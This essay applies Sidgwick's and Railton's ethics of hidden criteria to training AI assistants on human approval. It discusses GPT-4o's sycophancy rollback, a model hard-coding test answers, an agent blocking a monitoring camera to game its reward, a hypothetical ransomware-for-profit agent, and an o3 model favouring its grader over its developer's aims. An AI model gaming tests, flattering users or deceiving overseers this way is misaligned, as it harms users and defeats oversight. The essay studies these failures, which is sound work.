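In the example where 2% of the tests are wrong, the helper earned approval only 98% of the time because it refused to pass the wrong ones. If the instructions permit passing them, it earns approval every time, and training no longer favors the approval-seeking motive over the helpful one. Similarly, a child praised for bluffing at cards may say the same words as a child praised for lying about a broken window, but only the second child is learning that lying to people earns praise.

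Developers who want approval to serve only as a procedure can't work out what it will teach a model just by listing the acts that earned it. They also need to know the context of each act, and in particular whether a model that cared about users would have done it there. Both versions of the dosage exercise give the same reward, but their instructions differ and are part of the prompt, so the model learns to give that code in response to a different request in each version.

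The remedy is only partial. Højmark and colleagues note that models trained this way can still generalize badly. Permission also removes the conflict only for the flaws it covers, so developers need some idea of how their rewards can go wrong before they write the instructions. If they know which test has the misplaced decimal point, they would do better to correct that test.

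## When designers hold the criterion and the model follows the procedure

No one can correct the pharmacist's test until someone notices that it is wrong. In Railton's and Hare's accounts, the people who follow a procedure can often notice its errors themselves. Railton's Juan would change how he lives if he came to think it indefensible, and Hare's adults reconsider their principles when they can reflect calmly. In doing so, they can use whatever they learned while following the procedure.

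Approval training splits these jobs between two parties. The designers decide what the assistant is for and can change how they train it, but the assistant deals with patients. When the emphysema patient asks about surgery, the assistant has the patient's own description of the problem, though it may not act out of any concern for the patient's health. The designers want the patient to recover but receive only a thumbs-up, and neither they nor the assistant finds out about the week the patient spent reading about surgeons.

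Railton's counterfactual condition therefore has to apply to the designers and the model together. They meet it if, between them, they would change the assistant's answers when those answers stopped serving patients. To do so, at least one of them needs evidence other than approval, because approval can stay high while the answers get worse.

### Sidgwick and Government House

Utilitarians have long discussed a similar division between people. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, asked in *The Methods of Ethics* when to allow exceptions to ordinary rules, such as being honest and keeping promises. The handout *Utilitarianism as an esoteric doctrine* includes the passage. Sidgwick thought that a community of enlightened utilitarians might do well with refined rules that allowed exceptions for people of unusual intellect or character, but that announcing such rules in an ordinary community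 might weaken people's morals more than it improved them. He concluded that it may be right to do something secretly, or to recommend it to a friend, when it would be wrong to advocate it openly. He expected most people to find this conclusion shocking and thought it best that they should, so utilitarians would have to keep it fairly quiet too.

Philosophers call a moral theory esoteric if it implies that some people ought not to believe it even though it is true. Hare's theory need not be esoteric, because he tells people to follow simple principles without hiding his reasons. Parfit comes closer to Sidgwick's view when he suggests that a few people should keep believing consequentialism after everyone else has forgotten it. In a modern example quoted in the handout, the philosopher Peter Singer says that a consequentialist should advocate something less demanding if telling people that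 they must make real sacrifices for strangers would lead them to ignore morality altogether.

Williams called Sidgwick's outlook "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. Its defenders distinguish theory from practice, and Williams asked whose theory and whose practice they meant. For Sidgwick, one class of people understood the utilitarian justification for ordinary morality, and another lived by that morality without reflecting on it. Williams thought Sidgwick was at least realistic in specifying who would hold the theory, but deluded about what those people would be like.

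Others have made openness a condition of any morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on publicity quotes Kant's test that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its principle could not be made public. In the version now associated with John Rawls, moral rules must be suitable for everyone to know, teach to children and use in justifying themselves to one another.

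Railton replies that a publicity condition begs the question against consequentialism. Consequentialists judge acts by their consequences, and the condition would exempt the act of teaching people a moral theory. Railton also considers the fear that a theory without the condition could endorse manipulating people. He answers that no way of making decisions is safe from this, because a demon could increase manipulation whenever people obeyed Kant. In a footnote, he allows that whether anyone can justify a publicity condition is a difficult question that deserves a fuller discussion.

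De Lazari-Radek and Singer defend Sidgwick in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010). They think consequentialism seems to imply that it is sometimes right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly. They add that this helps explain how we can have reason to accept consequentialism while disapproving of some of its implications. The disapproval may be useful even when the act is right. Hooker, whose theory includes the publicity requirement and was one of their targets, answered them in *Publicity in morality* (2010).

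Railton's reply is a good answer to the claim that a secret morality could not be true, but it does not answer the more practical objection that people who are not told the theory cannot correct those who hold it. Suppose Sidgwick's enlightened few are wrong about how their rules affect everyone else. The people who live by the rules would feel the effects first, but they could not report that the rules were failing, because they do not know what the rules are for. A consequentialist has to take this objection seriously because it is about consequences.

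### What carries over to a model

Developers would struggle to keep their aims secret from a model, because models learn from huge amounts of text, including what developers publish about them. Anthropic and OpenAI also publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. In this respect, approval training is less like Government House than one might expect.

But a developer can end up with two doctrines without meaning to. Sidgwick's elite would teach simple rules openly and keep the real standard to themselves, whereas a developer may publish the real standard, such as care for users' long-term interests, and then reward something simpler. The hidden doctrine is then whatever training rewards, which even the developer may not know. A model that can work out both may recite the published aim but act on what training rewards. The late-stage o3 model that Højmark and colleagues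 studied behaved somewhat like this when it followed what it believed the grader wanted over what it believed OpenAI's leadership wanted.

Concealment also works badly once people know about it, as Sidgwick foresaw. In *Singer's Noble Lie Revisited*, the economist Bryan Caplan says that an interview with Singer about esoteric morality confirmed his suspicion that Singer's milder public statements were a "noble lie". Whether or not that is fair, anyone who knows that an author defends useful secrecy has a reason to discount what the author says. Researchers who train models on invented documents, or test them in staged situations, give later models a similar reason for doubt, since those models may read about the experiments.

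Kant's test applies to the principle behind an act, so it allows some secrecy. A company can announce that it keeps some of its test questions hidden, and the questions will still work. It could not announce that it makes its assistant agree with people so that they keep paying, because customers who knew this would stop believing the assistant. The company keeps this secret from its users, so Williams's complaint about the governed fits them better than it fits the model, whether or not a model can be wronged.

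The greatest difference from Sidgwick's case is that explaining the purpose of a rule helps less with a model than with people. Ordinary people already care about one another, so they can criticize a rule once they know what it is for. A model may be able to explain its designers' aim perfectly and still act on something else. Railton's converts to Kantianism would fail to revise their morality because they had forgotten the criterion behind it. This model could state the criterion but would have no commitment to it, so it would fail the counterfactual condition too.

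### OpenAI's update of April 2025

If the model cannot be relied on to object, the designers have to notice a problem themselves. They can miss one even when they hold a suitable criterion, as OpenAI did when it updated GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy. The update combined the new reward for users' ratings with other changes, including better use of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but together they probably weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy.

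Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, but none of those it used to decide on launches measured sycophancy. Its safety tests mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users, and their ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they used it were all favourable. The OpenAI experts who felt uneasy after talking to the model did not call the problem sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

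OpenAI trusted the numbers over an unease its experts could not fully explain. It began the release on Thursday, April 24 and finished it the next day, then spent two days watching how people used the model and what they said about it. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night the company tried to reduce the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

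An invented example shows why the experts' unease deserved more weight. Suppose one update in ten has a fault that makes the model too agreeable. Users like 90% of the faulty updates and 70% of the sound ones. Experts feel uneasy about 60% of the faulty ones and 10% of the sound ones, and for each kind of update their unease is independent of the users' ratings. If users like a new update, the chance that it is faulty rises from 10% to 12.5%, because they like faulty updates more often. If experts are also uneasy, the chance rises to 46%. The company should then wait if releasing a faulty update would do more than about 1.2 times as much harm as delaying a sound one.

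OpenAI changed course quickly, so it met something like the counterfactual condition, but the model contributed nothing to the correction. User feedback had helped cause the fault, but it also helped expose it, because people can like an answer when they first read it and tire of the model after a few days. The correction therefore depended on users being able to see the fault for themselves. They would notice flattery sooner than a polite answer that gave the wrong treatment for a collapsed lung.

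OpenAI's two accounts suggest different lessons. In the earlier one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This would make approval a better guide, since a month later the emphysema patient would know that the answer had not helped. But long-term satisfaction is still approval, and it can be wrong for years, as when someone remains grateful to an assistant that encouraged them to break with a sister over a misunderstanding.

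In the later account, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or unreliability, even if the only evidence was a measurement it knew was imperfect or its testers' impressions, and even if users liked the model. It also began adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process. These steps go further. The testers' verdicts are also human judgments, but training had not selected the model's answers for pleasing these particular experts, so it had not yet made their opinions less reliable as evidence. If OpenAI used their verdicts as another reward, it would lose some of that advantage.

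### Written standards

A written standard sets requirements beyond approval, so it gives designers something besides ratings to compare an answer with. For instance, the surgery answer failed by the standard of Anthropic's constitution, even though the patient liked it.

In training, though, someone has to decide whether an answer meets the standard. A grader who doesn't know that a collapsed lung is the usual cause of the patient's symptoms may believe that the surgery answer shows full concern for the patient's health, and that verdict becomes the approval that shapes the model. The document improves that approval by describing what the grader should look for, but it contains no information about the patient.

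OpenAI's case shows how approval can determine what a standard means. According to OpenAI's first account, the company starts from the principles in its Model Spec and uses signals such as thumbs-up ratings to teach models how to apply them. A model that should be supportive may then learn that being supportive means whatever users reward as supportive. OpenAI later acknowledged that stating its goals was not enough without good tests of whether its models met them.

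A standard could do more if the model adopted it. The model would then hold both the criterion and the procedure, as Juan does. An assistant that cared about patients and knew that its training favoured pleasant answers could correct for this during the conversation. Anthropic's preference for judgment over explicit rules makes sense from this point of view, because an assistant that knows only the rule cannot tell when the rule has stopped serving its purpose. Hare would point out that an assistant free to make exceptions may make bad ones.

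### A constitution that includes the distinction

In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models on a constitution whose seventh article says that consequentialism is mainly a criterion of rightness and need not be a method of deliberation. The constitution allows agents to use rules of thumb, social norms or moral intuitions when these reliably lead to better outcomes.

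They compared this constitution with three others. One was Kantian. Another drew on Aristotle's account of virtue and included an instruction to resist being shaped by reward signals and approval. The third, based on Aristotle's account of the natural slave, was for a "subordinate" agent that leaves all final ends to humans and regards obedience as its way of taking part in reason. This third constitution is close to a Government House arrangement written from the point of view of the governed.

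The researchers first trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, to be helpful without any concern for safety. For each constitution, a much larger model then criticized and rewrote the small model's answers to harmful requests, and the researchers trained the small model to imitate the rewritten answers. They trained some versions on many kinds of harmful request, and others on only harassment or only illegal acts. All four constitutions led to a refusal when a user requested ways to ruin a co-worker's reputation, but the reasons given were different for each.

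Before this training, more than 90% of the model's answers to harmful requests were unsafe. Even the least successful of the narrowly trained versions cut that rate by about 56 percentage points. The virtue model was safest after training on varied examples, but the consequentialist model was safest after training on examples of harassment alone. The models also responded to 360 statements about ethical beliefs, and most of the models favoured the outlook of their own constitution, though the subordinate models did so less clearly. In one set of sample answers, the subordinate model agreed that it should try to make as many people as possible happy and that it had duties to uphold regardless of the consequences. A model that takes its ends from others can accept both statements, so it would not be much help to designers who had chosen the wrong ends.

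This is some evidence that a model can pick up a moral outlook from a few hundred examples and apply it to new subjects. It does not show that the consequentialist model had learned the seventh article, because the statements mix up criterion and procedure. The model agreed with "I should try to maximize the happiness of as many people as possible" and scored as a utilitarian. But Juan might disagree with that statement, since he thinks people do more good when they are not always trying to. In another statement, the speaker claims to always follow precise rules, even when breaking them would do less harm. Someone who accepted the seventh article could follow rules that strictly and still deny that following them is always right. A model that had understood the article well might therefore score as less utilitarian than one that had learned to calculate consequences for every decision.

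A better test would give a model a rule that has worked and then show it that the rule has stopped working. For example, designers could tell an assistant to send people with chest pain to a certain clinic, and later let it read that the clinic has closed its emergency department. A sophisticated consequentialist would send the next patient elsewhere and tell the designers why. Another useful test would check whether a model keeps its outlook when later training rewards it for pleasing users. Del Pinal and colleagues trained their models only to imitate revised answers, so their training never rewarded approval over the stated criterion.

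### Checking what happened

The most direct way to avoid relying on approval is to measure outcomes. If hospital records show that patients who got the surgery answer arrived late, it doesn't matter how much anyone liked the answer. But a record or test covers only what somebody thought to measure, and a model rewarded on it may learn to satisfy only that measurement.

Farquhar and colleagues describe several ways for this to happen. In their programming task, a model could write code that recognizes each expected test and returns a stored answer, as the pharmacist's assistant did for a single dose. They also built a small simulated world in which an agent should push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera is pointed at the hole, and the game ends when it detects a box going in. The agent earns one point for each box and loses a hundredth of a point for each step. An agent that plans far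 enough ahead blocks the camera with a box so that it can push both into the hole. The second box raises its score as long as it takes fewer than 100 extra steps.

In both cases the measurement was wrong, but an accurate measurement can also leave out something the designers want. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent trained to make a profit that discovers it can do so by sending people ransomware, which locks their files until they pay. The profit is real, so measuring it more accurately would not help. The designers would have to remember that they wanted the agent to make its profit honestly.

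An outcome is therefore a better check if designers keep it out of the reward, as these researchers did with their high-quality programming tests. Even then, the check becomes less reliable as designers reuse it. If a company tests 20 faulty versions of its assistant on the same hidden cases, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass and the company will release a faulty assistant. Nobody trained a model on the hidden cases, but the company still selected one for passing them, so it needs new cases from time to time.

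Another proposal is to show people a simulated outcome before they rate an answer. The emphysema patient would see how the following week was likely to go and would probably not give a thumbs-up. This could reduce sycophancy if the simulation is accurate. Farquhar and colleagues are wary of it because a learner rewarded for outcomes can find plans that produce good-looking outcomes in ways nobody understands.

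### Approval that looks ahead

Farquhar and colleagues' own method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), relies on the overseer's forecast instead of later results. They prove that this removes the agent's incentive to influence later situations and rewards. In the world with the camera, blocking the view earns the agent nothing unless the overseer approves, and the agent trained with MONA did not learn to block it.

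The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval it is about to receive. It could describe a plan in a way that makes the overseer expect better results than the plan will produce. Letting the agent explain its actions would let an honest agent share useful information, but it would also make this kind of persuasion more likely. MONA would not have prevented OpenAI's problem, because a flattering answer gets its approval in a single step.

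The overseer can put a great deal of work into the forecast. Farquhar and colleagues suggest prediction markets or entire research projects, which can be too slow for a live conversation. This work improves approval but can't check it against what actually happened, because the method deliberately keeps outcomes out of the reward. If the doctors wrongly believe that surgery cures the patient's condition, even their careful forecasts will favour surgery.

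Poor forecasts also make the method harder to use. In the experiment with the boxes, the less accurate the overseer's foresight was, the further ahead the agent had to plan to do the task well. Planning further ahead also led agents to block the camera. Even with very inaccurate foresight, the researchers could find a setting in which the agent did the task and left the camera alone, but they knew what good behaviour looked like. Designers who didn't know this would have trouble choosing the setting.

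MONA can still help designers and the model meet the counterfactual condition, because an agent that gains nothing from interfering with later evidence leaves that evidence informative. A company could train its assistant on the doctors' forecasts and separately follow up a sample of patients. If the records showed that the doctors were too optimistic about surgery, the company could teach them to correct for this before the next round of training, without ever rewarding an answer based on how a patient fared.

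That arrangement still lets outcomes influence training, but more slowly. If the company corrected its doctors after every round, the assistant's past results would affect its future rewards, and answers that merely looked good in the records could become more common. In the loan experiment, the agent learned to exploit even a fixed judge. An overseer who never learned from what the agent had done would have no way to find out that the forecasts were wrong, but Farquhar and colleagues do not say how often an overseer can safely do so.
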